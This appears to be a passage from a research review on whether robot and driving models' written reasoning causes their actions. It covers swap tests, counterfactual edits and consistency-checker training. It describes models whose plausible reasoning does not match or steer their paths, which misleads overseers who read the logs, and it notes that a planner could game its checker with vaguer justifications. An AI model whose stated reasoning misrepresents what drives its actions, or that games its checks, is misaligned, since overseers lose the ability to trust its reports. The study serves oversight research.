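| Familiar tasks | Medium | 85 | 89 | 86 | 94 |
| Familiar tasks | Largest | 85 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| New combinations (2 tasks) | Smallest | 14 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| New combinations (9 tasks) | Medium | 11 | 13 | 23 | 26 |
| New combinations (13 tasks) | Largest | 16 | 16 | 38 | 53 |
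| Rephrased instructions | Largest | 73 | 71 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | Largest | 72 | 81 | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects swapped or added | Largest | 84 | 83 | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera angle | Largest | 28 | 23 | 25 | 45 |

The paper's headline gain of 8% on familiar tasks means 8 percentage points over the unchecked model, and it holds for the medium and largest training sets. The results for individual tasks give gains of 6.0, 7.6 and 5.6 points for the smallest, medium and largest sets, which don't quite match the published averages. Many familiar tasks were already near 100%, so the hard ones had the most room for improvement. On the moka pots, the check raised success from 66% to 88%, from 50% to 70% and from 80% to 90%.

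The gain of "up to 15%" over prior work compares the plan-writing model with and without the check. With the largest training set, the check raised the model's score on new combinations from 38% to 53%. The gain over V-GPS was 37 points. With the smallest training set, the check didn't help, although that test had only two tasks.

These are the 13 new combinations behind the 15-point gain.

| Task | No check | With check |
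|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese and tomato sauce in basket | 30 | 82 |
| Alphabet soup and butter in basket | 42 | 60 |
| Orange juice and tomato sauce in basket | 76 | 88 |
| Milk and tomato sauce in basket | 2 | 4 |
| Orange juice and butter in basket | 46 | 60 |
| Tomato sauce and butter in basket | 48 | 72 |
| Milk and butter in basket | 0 | 4 |
| Ketchup and cream cheese in basket | 50 | 74 |
| Tomato sauce and cream cheese box in basket | 94 | 96 |
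| Wine bottle in bottom drawer, drawer closed | 14 | 20 |
| Red mug on plate, pudding to the right | 14 | 38 |
| Red mug on plate, pudding to the left | 4 | 14 |
| Red mug on left plate, other mug on right plate | 80 | 78 |

With 50 trials, a difference of a few points on one task means little. The two milk tasks still fit the formula, since the judge has almost nothing good to choose from when the arm almost always fails. The soup and butter result is harder to explain. If ten independent attempts each had a 42% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the checked arm succeeded only 60% of the time. Perhaps the arm kept repeating its mistake from certain starting positions, or GPT-4o approved some bad candidates. On new combinations, the plan could also have been wrong.

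A written plan didn't always help either. On the familiar task of putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, but with a new background and camera angle, plain π0 succeeded in 72% of trials, the plan-writing model in 2%, and the plan-writing model with the check in 32%.

### What the check needs in order to work

In these tests, the robot acts in the same simulator that predicts the outcomes, so the predictions can't be wrong. Once a candidate passes, the software sets all ten copies to the state that candidate reached and continues from there. In effect, the arm gets up to ten tries at every step, and failed tries don't affect later steps. A real arm can't undo a failed try, such as knocking over the soup.

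For use outside a simulator, Wu and colleagues propose a learned model of the world or a digital copy of the workspace. But learned models make mistakes about the events that matter. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) shows cases in which such a model wrongly predicted that the robot would grasp an object or that its arm could move without obstruction. A later method, in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), avoids these prediction errors by scoring candidate actions directly, but it gives a person no predicted outcome to inspect.

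The judge, GPT-4o, also made mistakes. It sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and it did worse when objects hid one another. Suppose one candidate in ten is right, and the judge misjudges a tenth of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it would pass 9 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so the first to pass would be as likely to be wrong as right. The chance of an error also grows with the number of checks. In the real-robot sorting tests in *PLanAR* (2026), placing three objects took six checks of the robot's actions. If each check were 90% reliable and independent of the others, all six would be right only 53% of the time.

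GPT-4o also sees only the beginning and end of each candidate. Its instructions concern the object named in the step, so a candidate that knocks over a mug on its way to the soup could still pass.

### Approving a plan and approving a movement

Wu and colleagues call the mismatch between plan and outcome a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness", where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. They count text as faithful if the actions bring about what it describes, which is a weaker condition than requiring the decision to depend on the text. An arm might pick up the soup because the soup is nearest, and the outcome would still match the plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that agreement between text and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient,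 because a model can write consistent text and compute its action without using that text.

The runtime check gives the plan some influence. If the plan named the butter, a reliable judge would reject every candidate movement that grasped the soup. But the check can only reject movements the model has already generated, and it doesn't reveal why the model generated them.

A more direct test is to change the text and watch how the arm responds. The results for one reasoning VLA, DeepThinkVLA, are mixed. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that the objects named in its text influenced its movements. But in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered its written reasoning towards more accurate claims, and task success hardly changed.

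An overseer who approves the plan "pick up the soup" is approving only a sentence, because the model hasn't generated the movement yet. It will do that from the sentence, the camera images and random noise, so a second run from the same sentence could produce a different movement. On the familiar tasks, with the smallest training set, every plan was correct, but the unchecked arm's success rate ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the task. A reader could not have seen that difference from the plans.

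To approve the movement, the overseer needs to see it or its predicted result. The system in *Auriga Technical Report* draws the arm's route before the arm moves, and stops the arm if a stage ends too far from its target. With these and other aids, Astra succeeded in 59.2% of the 210 episodes. The preview is meant for the model, but a person could inspect it too. It can't show that an object will slip, so the stopping rule also matters.

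The written record of completed steps needs the same caution. In Karnik and colleagues' test set, another model judged that only 69.3% of DeepThinkVLA's original claims about whether it was holding an object were correct. An overseer who wants to know what the gripper is holding should look at the camera image.

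## A driving model whose written reasoning does not steer the car

A driving model has even more information to act on than a robot arm does. Besides camera images, its side inputs usually include the car's speed, recent movements and route. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning still matters when a model has these inputs. They trained a family of models that differed in their inputs and in what they wrote, then tampered with the text and the car's data to see how this affected the path.

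### What the model receives and writes

The training set, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs also used as a benchmark for planners. Each sample has images taken at one moment by eight cameras and a text prompt that gives the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and the next point on its route. The model has to write its reasoning and then a path, with a position and velocity for every 0.2 seconds of the next three seconds.

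In Song and colleagues' printed example, a car drives at 3.7 metres per second through what looks like a hotel drop-off area. The reasoning covers the lanes, traffic lights, signs, weather, nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and ends with a decision to slow slightly and follow a "continued gentle left curve to remain centered in the lane". A linking sentence then presents the path as based on this analysis.

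GPT-4.1 wrote the analysis and the decision for the training samples. It had the true positions of objects from the logs and, when it wrote the decision, the path the human driver went on to take. It was instructed to sound predictive and not to mention that it had information about the future. Reviewers checked 5,000 samples for accuracy, logic and agreement with the driver's path, and sent back only two. The method produces accurate text that fits the path, but the driving model is learning from justifications written with the answer already available, and it learns the linking sentence along with them. An overseer should give that sentence no weight, because it is part of the format.

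### Training without the reasoning, the images or the speed

Song and colleagues mainly used the VLM Qwen2.5-VL and tested each trained version on 14 types of situation, with 200 situations of each type. The *open-loop* score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the *closed-loop* score, a simulator moves the car along the planned path while the other traffic follows the recording. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives them for three-second plans.

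| What the model was trained with | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning and images, but none of the car's own data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The second row shows that writing the reasoning brought no measurable benefit. The third row is stranger, because the blind model did just as well. A second VLM, LLaVA-1.6, showed the same pattern, with 92.22 for the full version and 93.03 for the blind one.

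The fall to 54.56 is weak evidence that the written reasoning doesn't affect the driving, though Song and colleagues treat it as further evidence of this. Any planner needs to know how fast the car is going, and still images from a single moment can't show it, so even a planner that faithfully followed its written reasoning would do badly without the speed. The intermediate versions support this explanation, because the largest drop came when the velocity was removed. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 82.82 without the history, to 57.70 without the velocity as well, and to 54.56 without the route too.

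Comparing the first two rows is a better test, but they come from two separately trained models, and the one that never wrote any reasoning may have learned to do the same work internally. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that such comparisons can't show whether one fixed model's path depends on its own text. Testing that requires changing the text while keeping everything else the same.

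### A score that extrapolation can earn

How can a blind model score 92.92? Part of the answer is in the scoring rule. For each situation, nuPlan checks whether the plan passes five thresholds and combines the results, each 1 or 0, as

Score = 100 × M × (2A + 2F + H + K) / 6

A plan can be several metres off the driver's path and still get full marks. A is 1 if the plan's average distance from that path is at most 8 metres, and F is 1 if its distance at the end is at most 8 metres. H and K are defined the same way for errors in heading, with a limit of 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees. M is 0, which makes the whole score 0, if more than 30% of the plans in that situation stray over 6 metres from the driver's path at any point.

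In the hotel example, the car's recent motion is enough to predict roughly where the driver will go. The car's sideways velocity, counting left as positive, was −1.27 metres per second three seconds ago, then −0.85, then −0.45, and is now −0.10. It has been rising by about 0.39 metres per second every second. If that trend continues and the forward velocity stays at 3.71 metres per second, the car will be 11.1 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the left after three seconds. The human driver ended up 9.8 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the left, so the prediction is off by about 1.4 metres, without using any images, traffic information or reasoning. The full model's average error at three seconds was 1.02 metres across the whole test set.

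The blind model also did about as well as the full one in harder situations. Song and colleagues sorted the 14 types by difficulty, and in the hard group, which includes turns and lane changes, the blind model scored 91.53 and the full model 91.31. The blind model even scored slightly higher than the full one when the car was waiting for a pedestrian to cross. Presumably the car's speed of zero was enough information, since a stationary car will often be in the same place three seconds later.

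*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) had reported a similar problem with nuScenes, another widely used dataset. The car's own state dominated open-loop results, and a simple network could use it as a shortcut to strong scores. The blind model's results therefore reflect the benchmark as well as the model. They don't show that the reasoning would still have no effect in situations where extrapolation fails, such as a child running into the road.

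### Why the text has little to add

Like the robot arm, a driving model can learn to do well without using its own words, and the reason can be put more exactly. Let A be the path the human driver took, T the written reasoning and S everything else the model receives when it produces the path. Once S is known, the most that the reasoning can add to a prediction of the path is

I(A;T|S)

If S nearly determines the path, this quantity is close to zero, however accurate and relevant the text is. Training then does almost nothing to make the model's path depend on the text.

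DriveMind's training text did contain a hint about the answer that S did not, because GPT-4.1 could see the driver's path when it wrote each decision. But the hint was vague. "Gentle left curve" fits thousands of paths, whereas the model has to give fifteen positions to the nearest centimetre. In *Drive-R1* (2025), Li, Tian and colleagues likewise describe written reasoning in general as coarse and ambiguous compared with the numbers that planning requires. They also found that driving VLMs tend to rely on the history and plan well without really understanding the images.

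So a side input can keep the text from affecting the car's actions even when nothing is wrong with the text. The side input only has to predict the action well, and more precisely than words do.

### Swapping the written decision

The most direct way to test whether the written reasoning steers the car is to change it. In a *swap test*, the model writes its reasoning as usual. The tester then replaces the decision with one that calls for a different manoeuvre, such as stopping instead of continuing, and makes the model produce its path from the altered text, using the same images and car data. The path should change if it depends on the decision.

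When Song and colleagues swapped the model's written reasoning, the open-loop score was 92.39, compared with 92.56 for the full model with its own text. If the model had regularly braked or sped up as the swapped text required, many of its paths would have been off by more than 6 metres and the score would have fallen. This test is better evidence than any of the training comparisons because it changes the text while keeping the model the same.

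The test has two weaknesses, though. First, Song and colleagues replaced only the final driving decision, so the model could still have used its descriptions of the lanes, lights and vehicles. Second, the score is coarse. A car that followed a swapped instruction to change lanes would end up perhaps 3 or 4 metres to the side, well inside the 6-metre limit. A car that wrongly pulled away from a standstill, accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, would be 4.5 metres out after three seconds and would also pass. A steady score therefore rules out large, frequent effects on the path, but not smaller ones that would matter a great deal on the road.

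Manalu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far the path itself moves. They also add a control that Song and colleagues' test lacks. Any change in wording may shift a model's output a little, so they have a language model paraphrase the original decision, measure the shift that this causes, and subtract it from the shift caused by the swap:

effect of swap = shift after swap − shift after paraphrase

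They applied this to four existing driving models without retraining them. The two Alpamayo models were more sensitive to the content of their reasoning in some tests. The table shows the other two, AutoVLA and ORION, on nearly 800 scenes. Each figure is how much farther the path moved, on average, than it did with a paraphrase, in metres. The last row instead gives the full shift when the cameras went blank.

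| Change | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|
| Decision swapped for one from another scene | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.016 | 0.107 |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 0.196 | −0.018 |
| Reasoning replaced with meaningless filler | 0.393 | 0.194 |
| Reasoning deleted | 0.450 | 0.178 |
| Camera images blanked | 2.37 | 2.41 |

An opposite decision from another scene moved AutoVLA's path by about a centimetre more than a harmless rewording did. The rewritten decision had a larger effect, about 20 centimetres, so AutoVLA's text does have some influence on the path. ORION's result is less surprising, because its planner receives a vector that the language model produces alongside the written words, not the words themselves.

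Deleting the text changed the path much more than swapping it did, but deletion tests can mislead. These models always have some reasoning in that position, so an empty space is an unfamiliar input and can change the path for that reason alone. A tester who only deleted the text might wrongly conclude that AutoVLA was following its reasoning.

Unlike Song and colleagues' own model, both models reacted strongly when the images were removed. So written reasoning can fail to affect a planner's path even when the planner uses the images. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *CausalDriveBench* when they gave a model called OpenREAD rationales that called for incompatible manoeuvres. Its path stayed the same whenever it had images of the scene. They tested only one scene, so the result shows only that this can happen, but it is consistent with the idea that the text had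 no effect because the model was relying on the images.

### When the text matches the path anyway

Manalu and colleagues also checked, on the same set of scenes, whether AutoVLA's path went to the side that its reasoning named. It did in 187 of the 202 cases (93%) where the model had committed to left or right. An overseer who compared the log with the car's behaviour would see this agreement and naturally conclude that the reasoning controlled the car.

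As with the arm, though, agreement between the words and the path doesn't show that the words steer the car. The swap result suggests that they usually agree because both come from the same images and data. If so, the text predicts the path fairly well in ordinary conditions, but not when the inputs conflict and the words follow one input while the path follows another. Song and colleagues deliberately created two such conflicts.

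### A false sideways speed

In the first, they left the images alone and added a small sideways component to the velocity in the prompt, equal to 10% of the car's speed. The end of the planned path moved 5.89 metres to the side, which is more than the width of a lane. (An earlier version of the paper gave larger figures, 8.71 metres for a model with reinforcement learning and 7.58 for Omnidrive, an existing method that they rebuilt.)

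Drift alone would not usually move the car 5.89 metres sideways. At a forward speed of 10 metres per second, a sideways velocity of 10% of that speed moves the car 3 metres in three seconds. To drift 5.89 metres in the same time, the car would have to be travelling at almost 20 metres per second, about 70 kilometres per hour. Unless the test cars were mostly going fast, the models must have treated the false figure as the start of a turn and planned a larger sideways movement than the figure implied.

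Song and colleagues argue that a model that was really reasoning from the scene would have ignored the false velocity, because the images show the car's true position and heading. But the images come from one moment and don't show movement. The history in the prompt was better evidence of the error, because it didn't fit the new velocity. It's also normal for a planner to rely on its speedometer. The swerve alone shows that the path depends heavily on the velocity in the prompt, but not that the reasoning has no effect on the path.

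In one example, the car was driving straight, and the model's written reasoning was correct and much the same with or without the false figure, but the path veered off to the left or right. In another, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby, and the model wrote that it should remain stopped, then planned a swerve. A ten per cent offset would not change a speed of zero, so either this car was still rolling or this example used a different offset. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the reasoning was accurate but not complete for the decision, because it left out whatever pushed the path sideways.

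### An argument for a left turn, followed by a right turn

In the second conflict, Song and colleagues mirrored the car's history but left its present velocity and the images unchanged, so that a car that had come from the left now appeared to have come from the right. Both models they tested this way, Omnidrive and the reasoning model with reinforcement learning, consistently reversed the direction of the planned manoeuvre.

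The reasoning model's output often contained a correct argument, based on the scene, for a left turn, followed by a path that turned right.

The hotel example can show what this would look like in a log, although Song and colleagues don't report using it for this test. Suppose somebody reverses the sign of the three past sideways velocities, so that they become 1.27, 0.85 and 0.45, and leaves the present one at −0.10. The trend now points to the right, and the same extrapolation as before puts the car about 2.4 metres to the right after three seconds. The images still show a road that bends left, so the overseer reads that:

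- the car is in a lane that curves gently to the left;
- no vehicle or pedestrian threatens it;
- it should follow the curve, move slightly left and slow down a little.

These points are all true, and a careful reader would approve the decision. The decision is followed by the sentence that presents the path as the result of the analysis, and then by fifteen lines of coordinates in which the sideways position becomes more and more negative. Only someone who checked the signs in those lines would notice that the car was about to leave its lane.

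This is strong evidence because the contradiction arises within a single output, so it doesn't depend on comparing two trained models or on a coarse score. The test is artificial, since a car's history isn't mirrored in normal use. But sensors do fail, and when the position or speed data is faulty, an overseer would want the written reasoning to reveal that something is wrong, whereas the reasoning in this test would have reassured them.

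### Where the model's attention goes

Song and colleagues also looked inside the model trained with reinforcement learning. A language model produces each new token from a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens, and these *attention* weights can be added up by source. The table shows each source's share of attention at three depths in the network while the model was writing its path.

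| Source | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| The car's own data | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Written reasoning | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |

While the model wrote its reasoning, the images' share rose to 11.52% in the final layer. Song and colleagues conclude that the model uses the images when it reasons but relies "almost exclusively" on the car's data when it plans.

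The table doesn't support that. The reasoning had a larger share of attention than the car's data in the early and middle layers, and about a fifth even at the end. If attention measured influence, the reasoning would be one of the main influences on the path, which would contradict the swap test. Attention is probably a poor measure of influence, because a token can have a large weight and still contribute information that makes no difference to the result. The reasoning also runs to hundreds of words and the car's data to a few lines, so the same total share means much less weight per word of reasoning. The images' tiny share is weak evidence too, since the text comes after the images in the prompt and its vectors may already have absorbed information from them. These figures can suggest where to look, but they don't establish what caused the path.

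### Training that might have restored the link

Perhaps the reasoning is idle only because of how the model learned. To find out, Song and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The model writes eight answers for the same situation, each answer receives a reward R, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of the group

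For the model that already wrote reasoning, 45% of the reward depended on the positions in the path, 45% on the velocities and 10% on the format. Its open-loop score barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.25. An untrained model given only this reinforcement learning scored 77.84 with the car's data and 27.84 without it. Song and colleagues call GRPO the most promising way to link reasoning to the path, and they take its failure as their most compelling evidence. That seems too strong, because the reward depended on whether the path was right and not on how the model got there, so a path found by extrapolation was rewarded as much as one found by reasoning.

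Next they added a reward equal to the share of important things in the scene that the reasoning mentioned, counting traffic lights, relevant signs, and vehicles or people within 20 metres. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them, but the false sideways speed still moved their paths by 5.77 metres in one version and 4.42 in the other. A developer who rewards fuller descriptions may well get reasoning that covers more of the scene, and so is more convincing, while the path still depends on something else.

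Model size might also matter, since the trained models had only about 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues report the same disconnect in GPT-4o, a much larger model that they tested without any driving training. This is evidence against the idea that scale alone fixes the problem. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and had never learned to produce paths in this format, so its result doesn't show how a large, recent model trained to do so would behave.

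The last variant split the training into two stages. The model first learned only to write reasoning. Then it learned to produce a path from the original input and its own reasoning, so it could no longer benefit from GPT-4.1's knowledge of the future. This version scored 91.64, and 49.61 without the car's data. Removing that data repeats the weakest test in the paper, because any planner would do worse without the car's speed. It would have been more informative to swap the reasoning again, or to withhold the images in the second stage so that the path could depend on the scene only through the text. Even then, the reasoning might not have affected the path on this benchmark, where a model with the car's data, no images and no reasoning already scores 92.92.

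## A driving model trained to make its reasoning and its path agree

Song and colleagues rewarded their models for accurate paths and for mentioning more of the scene, but not for writing reasoning that matched the path. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model to make its reasoning and path match. They distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves the model's performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe hazards might make a model better at detecting them, even if the descriptions don't affect its choice of action.

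### Better paths without better reasoning

Developers often train a reasoning VLA in two stages. The model first learns to imitate recorded drives that come with written explanations, and then reinforcement learning improves its driving. If the explanations guide the driving, they should tend to improve along with it.

Foutter and colleagues checked this on Alpamayo, NVIDIA's open driving model, which explains each path in a sentence. They compared two versions of the model, saved before and after reinforcement learning. For each of 200 samples, an annotator looked at the camera image and both explanations, and judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's, separately for sideways and forward position.

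Sideways position improved most reliably in scenes where the later explanation was better, but it also tended to improve where both were equally poor, and even where the earlier one was better. When the two explanations were similar, forward position improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene.

Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right. A better path with the same explanation doesn't show that the path ignores the explanation, because a model could write "slow down for the red light" both times and brake better the second time. Cases where the explanation gets worse and the path gets better are stronger evidence, but they show only that something besides the explanation affects the path.

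NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the model's reasoning by 45%, as scored by another model, and the reasoning's consistency with the model's actions by 37%. Both findings can be true even if the explanations, though better on average, are not the reason the paths improve.

### Overwriting one step of the text

To define faithfulness more exactly, Foutter and colleagues divide the text into three steps. Their planner describes the scene, justifies a move, and declares a manoeuvre with one label for speed, such as "yield", and one for steering, such as "lane keeping". Write o for what the model observes (the camera images and the car's own state), z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three steps, and a for the path. Faithful reasoning would form a chain:

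o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

Somebody can test the chain by overwriting one step and letting the model continue from there. The model is *mechanistically faithful* if, for every step k and every replacement z′,

p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, earlier steps) = average of p(a | z₃) over the later steps that follow from z′

Here "do" means that someone sets the step by hand. The left side gives the probability of each path after the change, with the images still available to the model. The right side doesn't contain o, so the equation holds only if the images can't affect the path except through the text. In Foutter and colleagues' example, changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the images must not be able to restore the original path.

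This is the delivery robot's text bottleneck inside a single model, and it is too strict if taken literally. The printed vocabulary has 7 speed labels and 11 steering labels. These make 77 combinations, so the path could carry at most log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits, of information about the scene. A planner given only "speed adapt, lane keeping" would lack information about the lane's curvature and the car's current speed. In practice, Foutter and colleagues' planner still has the image when it generates the path. Under a more realistic standard, the text would determine the manoeuvre and the images would supply the geometry. But a planner with access to the images can also use them to override the text.

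### Five checks from the scene to the path

Foutter and colleagues consider overwriting generally impractical as a training objective. They instead use five checks on the finished output, each testing whether two parts are consistent.

| Check | Parts compared | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Image and scene description | The description mentions a cyclist who isn't there |
| E2 | Scene description and justification | The justification relies on a red light, but the description has a green one |
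| E3 | Justification and manoeuvre labels | The justification argues for stopping, but the label is "pass" |
| E4 | Manoeuvre labels and path | The label is "turn right", but the path goes straight |
| E5 | Justification and path | The justification promises a full stop, but the path only slows |

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. E5 is needed in addition to E3 and E4 because labels are broad. For example, a path that only slows the car can fit the label "yield" but contradict a justification that described stopping.

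The judge that applied these checks was more lenient than the table suggests. For E2, it was told to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. A description that left out a pedestrian and a justification that depended on that pedestrian could therefore both pass. For E5, the judge had to pass any justification too vague to make a specific claim about movement. "Proceed with care" fits almost any path, so a planner trained on these judgments could score higher by writing vaguer justifications.

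### Why agreement doesn't certify cause

Suppose two planners approach a red light. Both write that the light is red and the car must stop, choose the label "stop", and stop. The first planner generates its path from the label, and the second from the red light in the image. Both would pass all five checks at every red light. If somebody overwrites the label with "set speed tracking" (holding a cruising speed), the first planner drives on and the second still stops. Only overwriting the label reveals this difference, as it did when Song and colleagues swapped their model's decisions.

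Foutter and colleagues argue that passing the checks is still necessary, because a mechanistically faithful model would pass all five if the judge were perfect. This is convincing for the link between the text and the path. If the path follows from the words in their ordinary sense, it will agree with them, so a contradiction shows that something else affected it. The argument is less convincing for E1, because a model that wrongly described a road as empty, and drove on because of that description, would satisfy the causal definition but fail the check. The false caption that sent the delivery robot into an occupied aisle was likewise inaccurate but faithful.

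In existing driving models, the stated reasoning can match the car's movement without causing it, or affect the movement without matching it. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 in a driving simulator. They measured how often the stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down matched the car's movement, then replaced the text to see whether the movement changed.

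ORION's intention matched its movement 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. But the meaning of its text didn't determine the path. When the researchers inserted a text that had accompanied braking, the predicted path became shorter at 81.9% of time steps. The same words in random order shortened it at 81.4%, and the word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect on distance.

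Alpamayo 1.5's text matched its path less often, and in one situation only 13% of the time, partly because the text still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl. The text did affect the car, though. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead left Alpamayo 20.1 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the text's effect, since Alpamayo was trained on real roads and the simulated images may have weakened its use of vision.

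On recordings of real drives, Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect. Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path 14.5–19.5% as much as blanking the cameras did. The path went to the side the text named in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance.

That last figure probably makes the agreement look worse than it is, because Manalu and colleagues judged which side the car moved to from the sideways position of the path's endpoint. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how this can mislead with an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road bent to the right, and the car had moved left within its lane. When people judged 100 of Alpamayo's explanations that were sound in themselves, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74.

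### Pinocchio and its teacher

Foutter and colleagues named their automatic checker Pinocchio. It is a VLM with 4 billion parameters that estimates the probability that two parts of an output are consistent. To train it they needed plenty of inconsistent outputs, so they collected 40,000 examples in four equal groups:

- explanations that Gemini had written for recorded human drives;
- outputs from their own planner before reinforcement learning;
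- outputs in which one part came from a different scene;
- outputs into which Gemini had written one subtle contradiction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every example on all five checks, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the speed.

Four people labelled 100 of the examples so that the researchers could compare Gemini's labels with theirs. The table includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives Pinocchio's accuracy against Gemini's labels on 250 new examples, with consistent and inconsistent pairs weighted equally.

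| Check | Gemini matched the human majority | Kappa, two people | Kappa, Gemini and one person | Pinocchio's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 78 of 90 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 81% |
| E2 | 79 of 91 | 0.526 | 0.385 | 78% |
| E3 | 90 of 95 | 0.685 | 0.720 | 94% |
| E4 | 83 of 94 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 88% |
| E5 | 83 of 94 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 90% |

On four of the checks, Gemini agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. E2 is the exception. Foutter and colleagues defend it by noting that Gemini's kappa with the majority was 0.523, almost the same as the 0.526 between two people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is steadier than any one person and the calculation left out ties. The problem with E1 is that people often disagreed about whether a description fitted the image. One annotator's kappa with each of the others was only about 0.26.

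Wu and colleagues had filtered a robot's movements at run time, but Foutter and colleagues used their checker to change the model itself. They trained the planner on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Song and colleagues had tried, and this reward:

R = −(average path error in metres) + Σ ln P(consistent) + format reward

The sum runs over the five checks. If Pinocchio gives a check a probability of 0.9, the reward falls by about 0.1, but at 0.01 it falls by 4.6. One clear contradiction therefore lowers the reward as much as 4.6 metres of average path error, which is more than the trained planner's typical error. The format reward is 1 for a well-formed output and −10 otherwise.

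### More agreement for a slightly worse path

Foutter and colleagues tested the planner on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and compared it with planners trained from the same checkpoint with different rewards. The "general judge" in the table is a VLM with no special training that scored each output against the reference explanation and path. The "swap reward" favoured planners that gave their path a higher probability after their own text than after text calling for a different manoeuvre.

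| Training | Path error (m) | All five checks passed | E1 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path error only | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| General judge | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Swap reward | 4.196 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Compared with training on path error alone, Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points but also increased path error by about 16 centimetres, or 3.7%. Results on held-out American scenes were similar. The gain in consistency is large relative to the added error, though nearly four in ten outputs still failed at least one check.

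Training on path error alone raised full consistency from 27.7% to 43.4% (second row of the table), although the reward did not measure agreement. This is probably because the planner had already learned to write explanations that fitted what human drivers did, so its paths came to agree with the text as they became more like the human ones. Agreement can therefore increase even if the path never starts to depend on the text.

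The swap reward came closest to the causal definition, because it directly favoured paths that were less likely when a different text came before them. But it left consistency almost unchanged. Either it failed to make the path depend on the text, or it succeeded and the five checks couldn't detect the change. Overwriting the text would show which happened, but Foutter and colleagues report no such test for this planner or for the one trained with Pinocchio.

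Gemini graded all these results. It had also written the explanations that the planner first learned to imitate and supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio. The planner was therefore trained towards an approximation of Gemini's judgments, and part of its gain may come from learning what Gemini tends to accept. This probably doesn't explain all of an 18-point gain. The lead of about 4 points over the general judge is much less secure, and that judge did better on E1, where Pinocchio was relatively weak.

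### Hazards painted into 66 scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, where a model can't rely on patterns learned in training. To test this, they had Gemini add one hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 German scenes. Each planner ran on both the original and the altered image. Gemini then compared the two outputs and scored the text, the path and the connection between them from 0 to 2. The table shows only the number of full scores, calculated from the published percentages.

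| Planner | Text identified the hazard and a response | Path responded suitably | Text, path and hazard fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| General judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Path error only | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

The paper's abstract presents the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is five scenes against three. If Gemini had marked one scene down for the first planner and one up for Alpamayo, they would have tied. The difference in suitable paths, 21 against 10, is better evidence that the new planner reacts to hazards, although path-only training managed 16. (Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes, presumably because one went unscored.)

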